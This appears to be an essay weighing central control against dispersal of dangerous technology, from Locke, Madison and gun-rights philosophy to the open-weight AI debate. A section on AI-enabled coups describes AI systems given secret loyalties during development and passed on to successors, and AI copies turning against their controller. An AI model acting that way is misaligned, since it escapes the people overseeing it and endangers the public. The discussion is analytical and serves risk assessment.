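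A longer delay helps only until the defence is in place. For the business system, extending the delay from four months to six removes the exposure, and a seventh month adds nothing. If its owner does no work until the open-weight model appears, even a year's delay only postpones the same six months of exposure.

The software times also understate the delay, because they begin when a repair already exists. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that a search of the core of the Linux operating system found 948 serious flaws. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux had repaired 61. At that rate the rest would take nearly five months, about as long as the lag itself, and the repairs would still have to reach people's computers. Maintainers might well speed up, since the reports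 had only begun to arrive and OpenAI's system also proposed repairs.

Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can try to exploit it before users update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws after Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published the repairs but before users received them. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after a repair to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). This central control of information is meant to give dispersed defenders time, but it works less well when a model can infer the flaw from the repair.

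Developers can also delay a release themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used it. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but less than the 19 days a finished Firefox fix typically took to reach a release.

Delay helps less against an engineered disease. Anthropic expects defence against one to take years even in the best case, and researchers can't start on a vaccine until they know the agent. They can use the extra four to seven months to work on broader protection, such as cleaner indoor air, but they can't complete most of that work in that time. Defence against engineered diseases therefore requires either a much longer delay or preparations that begin well before a dangerous model exists.

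## When the controller is the defector

A restriction can stop every private defector and still leave people in danger from the authority that enforces it. Hobbes accepted this danger because he thought civil war was worse than anything a ruler was likely to do. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that only a fool would accept such a bargain.

### Locke and Madison on armed rulers

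Locke writes in section 93 that under an absolute ruler, everyone lives under the law except the man with the most power to do harm. He compares people who accept this to someone who guards against polecats and foxes but thinks it safe "to be devoured by lions". In section 137 he adds that people who submit to such a ruler have "disarmed themselves, and armed him, to make a prey of them". He argues that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because the commander is 100,000 times as strong as any one of them and nobody can be sure that he means any better.

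Separate men rarely want the same thing at the same time, so a victim usually faces only one or two of them and can ask the others for help. But Locke assumes that each man has only one man's strength, so his argument gets weaker as the weapons one person can hold get more destructive. If each of the 100,000 men could destroy a city, and had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of losing at least one city that year would be 9.5%, and many people would then prefer the commander.

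Locke wanted people to give up their private power to punish and hand it to a government that rules by settled, published laws. He held that they may resist a government that betrays their trust.

Critics of the proposed United States constitution feared that a federal army would crush the states. James Madison responded in *The Federalist Number 46* (1788). He reckoned that the country could support at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, who would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or 17 to 20 for every soldier. The citizens would also have officers from among themselves and state governments to organise them. Madison left open whether Europeans could overthrow their kings with weapons alone, but he was sure they could if they also had local governments of their own.

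His argument therefore relies on organised bodies as much as on armed individuals. Such bodies can also fight for a bad cause, as eleven southern states did from 1861 to preserve slavery. Comparing the number of soldiers with the number of citizens made sense only while both carried similar muskets.

### Cheap and expensive weapons

By 1945 governments had tanks and bombers that no militia could match. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published that October, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks and battleships "inherently tyrannical" and rifles and longbows "inherently democratic". Scores of countries could make rifles, and smugglers could carry them anywhere, so even poor nations could fight for their independence.

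Only three or four countries seemed able to build an atomic bomb. Orwell expected two or three huge states to agree tacitly never to use it on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate. He thought this would make the outlook for subject peoples even more hopeless. He also thought that a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

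Orwell was right that the great powers would avoid using the bomb on one another, but too pessimistic about subject peoples. Most British and French colonies became independent over the next three decades, even though Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads. A ruler can't use a nuclear bomb to collect taxes or arrest a protester, and dropping one on a rebellious city destroys what he wants to rule. For everyday control he needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, so his power depends on how many people he needs as well as on what his weapons cost.

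Politics can also determine which weapons a country adopts. For over a century the longbow was the best missile weapon in medieval Europe, yet only England relied on it, while France and Scotland kept the crossbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, attribute this to the danger of rebellion. Longbows were cheap and easy to make, but a ruler who wanted an army of archers had to train many of his subjects, and a rebellious noble could then recruit them. English kings were secure enough to take that risk, but French and Scottish kings were not.

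England was only relatively stable, since Henry Bolingbroke deposed Richard II in 1399, and a comparison of three countries can't rule out other explanations. But if Allen and Leeson are right, an armed population may result from secure government rather than cause good government. Their account also suggests that the rulers with the most to fear from their subjects, who may include the most abusive rulers, are the least likely to let those subjects have effective weapons.

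### Agreeing when to resist

Citizens strong enough to remove a ruler still have to act together. Weingast (1997) treats this as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. Cason and Mui (2012) turned his model into a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. The game has one ruler and two citizens, A and B, who can represent two groups in a society.

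When the ruler exploits a citizen, she loses 6 and he gains 3, because half of what he takes is lost. He fails if both citizens resist and succeeds otherwise. Resisting lowers a citizen's payoff by 1 whether or not the ruler succeeds. The table shows what happens if he tries to exploit both, with A's result first.

| The ruler exploits both | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −7, −6 |
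| A gives in | −6, −7 | −6, −6 |

This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both resist and another in which both give in. A should resist if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will too. The ruler therefore takes a considerable risk by exploiting both. He can instead exploit A alone and give B 1 of the 3 he gains.

| The ruler exploits A and pays B | B resists | B gives in |
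|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −7, 1 |
| A gives in | −6, 0 | −6, 1 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A expects this and gives in too. The ruler keeps 2, although the citizens could have stopped him at a cost of 1 each. Weapons that made resistance free would not change the outcome, because B would still lose her payment by resisting. Weapons would help if they let A defeat the ruler alone, but A might then be strong enough to exploit B.

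Weingast's solution requires the citizens to meet the same ruler repeatedly. Suppose they agree to resist any exploitation, and that if either of them breaks the agreement, the ruler exploits both from then on. Resisting on A's behalf leaves B 2 worse off in the current round, because she loses 1 instead of gaining 1, but 6 better off in every later round. Resisting is worthwhile if she values each round at more than a quarter of the one before. The ruler then expects resistance, so he exploits nobody.

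The agreement works only if both citizens recognise the same acts as exploitation. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had suppressed the Whigs with the support of the other political party, the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties joined to replace him. Their Declaration of Rights listed things no future king was allowed to do, so both parties knew when to resist. Most national constitutions last less than twenty years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting one must provide such shared signals and also lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites.

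Cason and Mui tested these ideas on more than 500 people. The citizens in their game always had enough power to stop the ruler, so the experiment isolates the problem of agreeing to use that power. The table shows how often rulers exploited someone in the later rounds.

| | No messages | Private messages between citizens |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Under 45% |

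Meeting repeatedly helped, but less than Weingast's solution implies, because a ruler can also take advantage of repetition. In a version where groups stayed together for eight rounds, there were 22 games in which the citizen whom the ruler had paid resisted in the first round and the ruler still exploited someone in at least six rounds. In 18 of those games, he switched to exploiting the citizen he had paid. When the experimenters hid who had resisted, citizens jointly resisted 25% of attempts at exploitation, up from 8%.

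The messages only told the other citizen whether the sender intended to resist, and the ruler could not read them. Both citizens resisted in at most 4% of cases when the paid citizen did not signal that she would resist, compared with 48% to 70% when both signalled it.

A controller that relies on surveillance to prevent attacks can also use it against people who resist. Bostrom's proposed system of cameras and microphones would reveal who had resisted and who planned to. Software that can find a lone attacker assembling a bomb can also find people organising a strike.

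### Armed and unarmed resistance

Madison assumed that citizens need weapons to defeat a government. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. Joining a march or a strike takes less training and commitment than joining a guerrilla force. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and friends in a large crowd, and may then refuse orders. Their refusal is like B refusing the ruler's payment in Weingast's model.

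Violent campaigns may fail more often partly because people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance, and so face harsher governments. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences between countries, but could not observe the same campaign with and without weapons. Many campaigns that researchers call nonviolent also include some violence. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, found that riots often accompanied unarmed transitions to democracy and were associated with political liberalisation. This casts doubt on strict nonviolence more than on resistance without guns, because rioters can throw stones and petrol bombs even where few people own guns.

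Both nonviolent and violent resistance have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded.

These figures don't measure deterrence, because if a ruler behaves well out of fear of an armed population, there is no campaign for researchers to count. But they do weaken the claim that an unarmed population is helpless. Unarmed resistance works largely by withdrawing cooperation from a ruler, so it depends on the ruler needing that cooperation.

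### Comparing the two risks

A society has to weigh abuse by a controller against misuse by many holders. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the controller abuses its monopoly, and *A* the resulting loss. Let *P* be the yearly chance that dispersal leads to a catastrophe, which rises with the number of holders, and *D* the resulting loss. If each arrangement completely removes the other's risk, the average yearly loss is *q* × *A* under central control and *P* × *D* under dispersal. Central control is then better if *q* is less than *P* × *D* / *A*.

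Suppose *P* is 0.1% and *D* is 1,000, so that dispersal loses 1 a year on average.

| Controller | *q* | *A* | Average yearly loss | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and voters restrain it and limit the damage | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | Central control |
| It has few restraints, but others can limit the damage | 5% | 100 | 5 | Dispersal |
| It rarely abuses its power, but nobody can limit the damage | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Dispersal |

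If the technology became easier to misuse and *P* rose to 1%, the average loss under dispersal would be 10 a year, and central control would be better in all three rows. But no restriction is perfect. At the original *P*, if the controller in the first row prevented only half the catastrophes, its total average loss would be 1 a year, the same as under dispersal.

These averages don't show whether a society can recover. Suppose that abuse and catastrophe are equally bad while they last, that *q* is 1%, and that *P* is 0.5%. Each may last ten years or be permanent. The table shows how many of the next 100 years a society would lose on average.

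| | Lasts ten years each time | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse by the controller (1% a year) | 9 | 37 |
| Catastrophe under dispersal (0.5% a year) | 5 | 22 |

If both losses are temporary or both are permanent, dispersal is better because its yearly risk is lower. But if people can remove an abusive controller after ten years and can never recover from a catastrophe, the society loses 9 years under central control and 22 under dispersal. If the controller can keep power permanently and the society can recover from a catastrophe, it loses 37 years under central control and only 5 under dispersal.

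Human extinction is certainly permanent, whereas past tyrannies have fallen through war, revolt, reform or a ruler's death. This difference favours central control when one attack could kill everyone. But past tyrants had foreign rivals and depended on many soldiers and officials, so their history is weak evidence of how long a controller without those weaknesses would last. Nobody has measured *q* for such a controller.

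### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the help of many people. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Suppose he needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If AI systems replaced 18 of them and always obeyed, the chance would rise to 81%. (Real commanders often wait to see who is winning, so their decisions are not independent.)

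Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone with access to an AI system during its development could give it a secret loyalty, which would take effect after the army or government had adopted it. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could have exclusive use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

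This forecast depends on AI being able to do the work of the people it replaces. Holding a capital city by force would require robots or automated weapons as well as software. But a plotter would only have to replace enough of the army that the remaining soldiers could not stop him by refusing orders. Protesters could then no longer win by persuading soldiers to stay in their barracks.

A controller that relies on AI systems also becomes vulnerable to them. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so they could all turn against the controller at once. The AI systems would then be the defectors, and they could use the controller's monopoly over the technology.

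Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build AI to refuse to help with coups and that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to powerful AI, so that no company or official can use it alone. Like Madison's division of force among state governments, this gives organised bodies the means to check one another without giving every citizen a dangerous capability.

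### One AI project or several

Some people have proposed that the American government should merge the leading artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects into one. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single project with having several. It was published by Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

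A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it might provoke a faster race with China. A single project could be harder to steal from, because the government would have fewer sites to guard and more reason to guard them, but it would also attract more determined spies. Forethought found neither consideration decisive. It was more confident that a merger would concentrate power, since no rival developer could expose the project's misconduct, compete for its customers or match its abilities. It tentatively concluded that a merger would be harmful on balance, and recommended work on safeguards that would help whether or not a merger took place.

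Several projects also mean more possible defectors. Suppose each project's leaders have a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power. With three projects, the chance that at least one group tries is about 3%. If the leaders of a single project would succeed half the time, three projects are safer only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success to below about one in six. Rivals that collude or depend on the same chip supplier would be less of an obstacle.

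Competition may also eliminate all but one project. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. Customers leave any agency that loses its fights, until a single agency dominates the area and resembles a state, though no one planned it.

AI could produce a similar outcome if it speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, the company's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to half a month, the same two-month lead makes them 16 times as capable. A lead that gives the company little power over anyone today could then be enough to overpower every rival.

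This reply to dispersal shows only that one winner is possible. Research may not speed up so much, because experiments take time and need scarce chips. Rivals can also catch up by copying, as developers do when they train a model on a stronger model's answers. And the United States alone had nuclear weapons for four years, yet the world did not end up with a single power.

If there will be a single winner, it may be safer to agree on limits to its power before it wins. A government that creates a central project can provide for courts, inspectors and divided authority in its founding rules. A company that wins a race has no such limits unless someone imposed them earlier. Those who favour having several projects could instead propose a rule requiring whichever company is furthest ahead to slow down or share its methods. To enforce that rule, a government would have to measure the company's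 lead and act while it was still strong enough to stop the company.

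## Whether people who would do no harm may be refused access

Even a controller that never abuses its power denies the technology to people who would have done no harm with it. Most people a gun ban disarms would never have shot anybody. Some philosophers think the ban is justified if it prevents more deaths than it causes. Others think each harmless owner has a right to their gun, and that saving more lives overall is not enough to override that right.

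### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. Owning a gun does not in itself harm anyone, and only a tiny fraction of the 77 million Americans who then owned one planned to commit a crime with it. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) similarly argues, without appealing to self-defence, that owning a gun isn't wrong in itself, so most owners have done nothing that would make it acceptable to coerce them.

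Huemer bases a stronger right to own a gun on self-defence. In his example, a killer breaks into a house, and an accomplice holds the victim down while the killer stabs him. Holding someone still for a few moments is normally a minor wrong, but Huemer considers it nearly as bad as murder here because it stops the victim from fighting back or running away. He applies the same standard to snatching the victim's gun and to a ban that has the same effect.

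A government doesn't know which people will die because of its ban, but Huemer thinks this is no excuse. He imagines a man who ties up a family of five where wolves roam, expecting the wolves to eat one or two of them. The man is no less guilty for not knowing which ones they will eat.

Huemer then argues that, to be justified, a gun ban would have to save "many times as many lives as it cost". Most people think a judge should not sentence an innocent defendant to death, even to prevent a riot that would kill several others. If disarming someone who then dies is comparable to murder, preventing several killings doesn't justify that either. Huemer gives no figure, but he would presumably reject a ban that saved 300 people but led to the deaths of 100 who could otherwise have defended themselves. He does not consider the right absolute, however. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he says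 that a sheriff should frame an innocent man if this would prevent a third world war.

The argument also works only if a ban would lead to many deaths. Huemer cites surveys that put defensive gun uses in the United States at between 760,000 and 3.6 million a year. But surveys easily exaggerate how common rare events are. If one in a hundred of 190 million adults wrongly reported using a gun in self-defence, the estimate would include 1.9 million uses that never happened. Huemer later called the evidence on gun control inconclusive. He thinks this leaves a ban unjustified, because the side that wants to violate a right has to show a very large benefit.

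### McMahan's reply

McMahan favours a nearly total ban on private guns, according to Leiter Reports' *More on guns, gun control, and related issues* (2012). He argues that a gun gives its owner an advantage over other people, but that this advantage disappears once they arm themselves too, and anyone still unarmed is in more danger than before. People who cooperate would therefore be safer if nearly all of them gave up their guns and the police kept theirs.

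Crummett and Swenson quote his answer to the accomplice example in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*. He argues that a ban takes away one means of self-defence but also leaves people with far fewer occasions to use a gun. Since he derives the right of self-defence from a right to security, he thinks a policy that makes a person much more secure respects the more basic right.

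In *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, Buchanan and Stell point out that this reply assumes both a fully effective ban and fully effective police protection. They say McMahan has shown at most that people would be safer under those conditions. An actual ban would leave many guns in circulation and create a black market, and the police would still arrive late.

Requiring full protection is too demanding. As one reader replied, guards cannot fully protect prisoners either, and few people conclude that prisoners should have guns. McMahan's argument requires only that each person be safer on balance. He notes that the American murder rate was 4.7 per 100,000 in 2011, compared with 3 per 100,000 in local jails between 2000 and 2010. But jails also search and lock up the people they disarm, which a town cannot do to its residents. A ban might also make residents safer on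 average without making each of them safer.

### People whom the police do not protect

The woman with the violent former husband may be less safe if she is refused a gun. Huemer adds the example of a man who has to walk home at night through gang territory. Disarming the attackers as well doesn't help either of them, because a much stronger man or a group can kill without a gun.

Harmless people who are refused access may have no legal claim to protection. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California held that Los Angeles County was not liable for failing to protect a woman whose former husband had shot her dead in a courthouse. Buchanan and Stell contrast this case with the duty of care that American authorities owe to prisoners. In an essay reposted as Brown Watch's *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, Huemer argues that a government that accepts no obligation to protect people cannot justly forbid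 them to protect themselves. The police may still help, but under the ruling a disarmed person cannot demand the protection that McMahan assumes.

The best answer for McMahan's side is to make exceptions. Crummett and Swenson describe the philosopher David DeGrazia's proposal to allow handguns only to people who pass a demanding safety course and show a special need, such as living far from the nearest police.

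Suppose a town has a million ordinary residents and 10,000 who face a particular threat. A gun ban lowers an ordinary resident's yearly risk of being killed from 5 to 4 in 100,000, but raises a threatened resident's risk from 100 to 150 in 100,000. Suppose also, for the table, that guns kept under an exemption put nobody else at risk.

| Policy | Deaths among ordinary residents | Deaths among threatened residents | Total |
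|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may own a gun | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total ban | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ban that exempts every threatened resident | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ban that exempts the half who can prove their need | 40 | 12.5 | 52.5 |

The total ban saves ten lives but leads to five deaths, so Huemer would reject it. The exemption removes his objection only if the town can identify everyone who needs it.

Crummett and Swenson defend restrictions even when some threatened people cannot prove their need. They think a policy respects the right to security if it makes each person safer as far as the government can tell. They use an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which runaway trolleys are heading down six tracks. At each track, one person is locked in a suitcase, either on the rails or on a footbridge above. Five of the six are on the rails, but nobody knows which five. Pushing the suitcase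 off a footbridge stops the trolley. This gives each person a five-in-six chance of living instead of one in six. It therefore seems right to push at every track, although this is certain to kill one person who would have lived.

Taking someone's gun isn't quite like this, because she becomes safer only when other people lose theirs. Crummett and Swenson reply with a case in which Abby and Bob are each about to receive a gun that suits the other's situation. Each has a 25% chance of surviving, which rises to 75% if someone swaps the guns. With both guns, Abby would have a 90% chance, but Bob's would fall to 5%. Abby can't reasonably object to the swap just because she would have been safer still with both guns. Likewise, a resident can't reasonably object to a ban just because she would have been safest as the only one with a gun.

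Huemer's best response to this kind of argument is the case of a sheriff who prevents a riot by fabricating evidence against whoever owns a car with a certain number plate, without knowing who that is. Each villager is more likely to be hurt in the riot than to own the car, so the plan makes everyone safer as far as the sheriff can tell, yet it still seems wrong. The cases differ because the sheriff's plan works only if an innocent person is punished, whereas the death of someone disarmed by a gun ban does nothing to make the ban work. But unlike the people in the suitcases, who can't tell anyone where they are, the woman can tell the government about her husband. A government that doesn't try to find out who is in danger can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

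### Nozick on risk and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why anyone may prohibit a risky act instead of allowing it and requiring compensation for any harm. His reasons include that people may fear an act even if they know they will be compensated, that no compensation is enough for some injuries, and that the person who causes the harm may be unable to pay. These reasons apply before anyone knows who will do harm, so they can justify stopping people who would have harmed no one.

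A rule against every risky act would forbid mines and railways. A single risky act may cause no fear because it is so unlikely to hurt anyone, but thousands of them together frighten everybody. Banning them all would be stricter than necessary, because some could continue without raising the total risk too far, so somebody has to decide which are worth the risk. Nozick says a society might allow trains because they are useful, but prohibit compulsory Russian roulette even if the gun had so many chambers that it was no more dangerous to a passer-by than the trains. He admits that people without a central authority have no obvious way of making such decisions.

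He also could not find a clear point at which a risk becomes a violation of rights. One idea is to set a limit on the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But defenders of natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is also an expected loss of a penny, so driving past a pedestrian might violate the pedestrian's rights.

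Nozick adds that those who prohibit a risky activity must compensate the people disadvantaged by the prohibition. For example, a society may forbid people with epilepsy to drive, although many of them would never have had an accident, but it must then help them get around. He applies the same principle to his private protection agencies. The dominant agency may stop outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods. Warren (2026) explains in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that the agency must in return protect the outsiders against its clients, charging some outsiders less than the service costs.

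Warren rejects this argument and draws on earlier libertarian critics. Murray Rothbard warned that if fear of a risky activity justifies force, it can justify any tyranny. Randy Barnett objected that a right is something others may not violate even if they pay. Warren would allow force against aggressive acts, such as an armed robber's attempt to enter a house, but not against known robbers merely for meeting for pizza. A writer for the Mises Institute argues that, by this standard, owning a gun does not in itself justify interference. But Warren concedes that the standard doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, which is a serious gap for technologies with which one careless person could kill thousands.

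### What a town owes the people it disarms

Nozick admits that he has not worked out the exact principle of compensation. A demanding version would require the town to leave each disarmed person no worse off than before.

The last row of the table includes 5,000 threatened residents who cannot prove their need. An alarm with a guaranteed police response costs $1,200 a year and brings each resident's risk of being killed back down from 1.5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, so deaths fall from 52.5 to 50. The town therefore owes each of them the price of the alarm less the $200 a year they no longer spend on a gun, or $1,000 a year. This comes to $5 million a year in total, or $5 for each of the million people whom the ban makes safer.

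The town can give an alarm to anyone who asks, without the proof it demands for a gun, because an alarm isn't a weapon. If 20,000 people ask, the cost rises to $20 for each ordinary resident, which is still a low cost for saving ten lives a year.

The alarm won't help a woman who lives an hour from the nearest police station, and money paid to her family after her death wouldn't compensate her. Nozick's principle therefore gives the town a strong reason to let her keep the gun.

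### From one death to a million

The number of deaths a weapon can cause matters even on Huemer's view, because he compares the lives a ban saves with the lives lost because of it. Suppose a ban on some weapon leads to five deaths a year among people who would have defended themselves with it, and prevents an average of one attack a year. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that "many times" means at least ten.

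| Deaths in each attack | Lives saved for each life lost | Does the ban save lives overall? | Does it save at least ten times as many as it costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | No |
| 20 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 million | 200,000 | Yes | Yes |

If each attack would kill a million people, the ban meets the tenfold requirement even if it prevents only one attack every 20,000 years.

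A defender of rights can object that such averages are not enough, because a ban only reduces a risk, whereas Huemer's sheriff knows that framing the man would prevent the war. Warren describes a view on which rights give way only when a catastrophe is imminent, as when "Professor Evil" has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. One holder with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking this year poses no imminent threat, but with a million such holders, at least one attack this year is more likely than not. Catastrophe is then close, even though almost every holder is harmless. Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether rights yield to "catastrophic moral horror".

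Allowing the activity and making those responsible pay for the harm also stops being an option when the harm is large enough. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, which no person or insurer could pay.

The controller's obligation to harmless people doesn't grow in the same way, because it depends on what they lose. An amateur biologist who is forbidden to keep a dangerous virus loses some knowledge and enjoyment, and a safer project might replace much of both. But a government could abuse this reasoning, as Rothbard feared. It could forbid almost anything if an unsupported claim that a technology might kill a million people were enough, so it needs evidence that the technology could kill that many.

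### Weapons that cannot defend anyone

A right based on self-defence covers a weapon only if someone can defend herself with it. *The Moral Right to Keep and Bear Firearms* bases its case for owning guns, from handguns to "assault rifles", on their defensive value. A flask of contagious virus has no defensive value, because a man at the bedroom door would not fall ill for days. It might also kill the neighbours. Taking it from the woman would not leave her less able to fight him off, so this differs from what Huemer's accomplice does.

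She could say that she keeps the virus as a deterrent. But she would then be threatening to kill people who had never attacked her, and a right of self-defence doesn't include that. Nozick also discusses a rule of proportionality, under which the harm a defender may do depends on the harm she faces. An epidemic would far exceed any limit based on one attacker. (Anyone who wanted such a weapon to resist a ruler would face the same difficulty.)

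Without self-defence, the only remaining argument against refusing access is the general presumption in favour of liberty. Huemer takes this presumption seriously and counts recreational shooting as an important interest. He would require the benefit of a ban to be much greater than the harm to the person it restricts. A ban that deprives people of a hobby but might save a million lives easily meets that requirement.

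Some dangerous things are also useful for defence. A laboratory may need a virus to develop a vaccine, and a company may need a hacking program to test its own computers. Most people need only the vaccine, so a controller can withhold the virus from them without leaving them less protected. But the company may have to run the program itself, because nobody else knows its systems well enough. If the controller refuses access and offers no equivalent protection, the company is in much the same position as a woman whom the town has disarmed and the police don't protect.

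## The dispute over freely downloadable AI models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its weights, the parameters set during training. A company can use one to test the security of its own computers without asking anyone for access, and an attacker can use the same model against the company. The argument that well-meaning users will contain the attackers became prominent in AI in December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that planned to give its work away.

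### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

The journalist Steven Levy asked the two men whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that "most humans are good" and already work together to contain the rest, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

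Altman's answer requires that cooperators outnumber defectors, which few people doubt. It also requires that cooperators can stop an attack if they have the same technology as the attacker, and that the technology does what its users want.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the exchange and challenges the second of these requirements. He writes that he would be relieved if anybody, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligent AI. He worries more about "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but skips safety testing in order to finish first. Suppose the careful "Dr. Good" is three years ahead and needs two years for tests. If he keeps his work secret, he finishes a year before Dr. Amoral, but if he publishes it, Dr. Amoral can switch on the same system at once, two years before the tests are complete. Publication therefore lets the least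 careful person decide for everybody, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Alexander thought openness was either unnecessary or dangerous. He granted that it prevents a monopoly if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but argued that a government would then have time to break up a company that was becoming too powerful. If AI improved so fast that it could overpower a government before the government noticed, he thought giving everyone the research would be reckless.

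In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard replied that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than most institutions could afford. Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral might learn from open research, but governments could detect their projects and stop them. His case for open research relies on computing power as a choke point and an authority that monitors it.

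Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) found the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial. In the longer term, he expected openness to make a monopoly less likely but the race closer, until the winner might be unable to take any safety measure that slowed it down. He favoured letting outsiders examine a project's safety work and goals, which does not require publishing everything a rival would need to copy the project.

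### What has changed since 2015

Willison (2024) reproduces an email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer to being built, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the finished product. In the meantime, he thought, sharing research was useful for recruiting staff. OpenAI now mostly sells access to closed models.

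Alexander has also changed his position. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he called himself neutral. He explains that in 2015 he expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms, which would let anyone who obtained them become a leading developer, but it turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing. People who download a model can use it and retrain it for their own purposes, but the model is already months old, and they can't turn it into something better than the leading developers have.

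The lag of about six months between closed and open-weight models also reassures him somewhat. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, people will have had that time to prepare with the help of the closed ones. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, so hobbyists are not undermining a solution that the big companies have already found.

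He also sees a benefit in open weights. Users only borrow a hosted model, under rules its owner can change. He compares people who depend on hosted models to serfs, and people who have their own model to free yeomen. But he doubts that open weights can last.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded three days later. The table lists the letter's premises about safety and his position on each.

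| Premise | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Attackers will use advanced AI | He shares the worry, and thinks open weights may increase the risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them |
| Defenders need comparable models | He denies that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |
| A few closed models are single points of failure | He does not dispute this, and agrees that open weights give customers more control |
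| More examiners make models safer | He denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |

The signatories take attackers' access to advanced AI as given, although publishing weights is one way attackers get it. They can reply, with good reason, that the strongest open-weight models come from China and that an American prohibition would not remove them. Amodei accepts that any effective control would have to include China, and thinks this may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

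On the second premise, Amodei is partly answering a stronger claim than the signatories made. They wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability", not that defenders always gain more than attackers. But if attackers gained more, broader defence would be a poor argument for release. The letter's only example of an attack is in cybersecurity, where one repair can protect every user. It doesn't mention biology, where he expects attackers to have a strong advantage.

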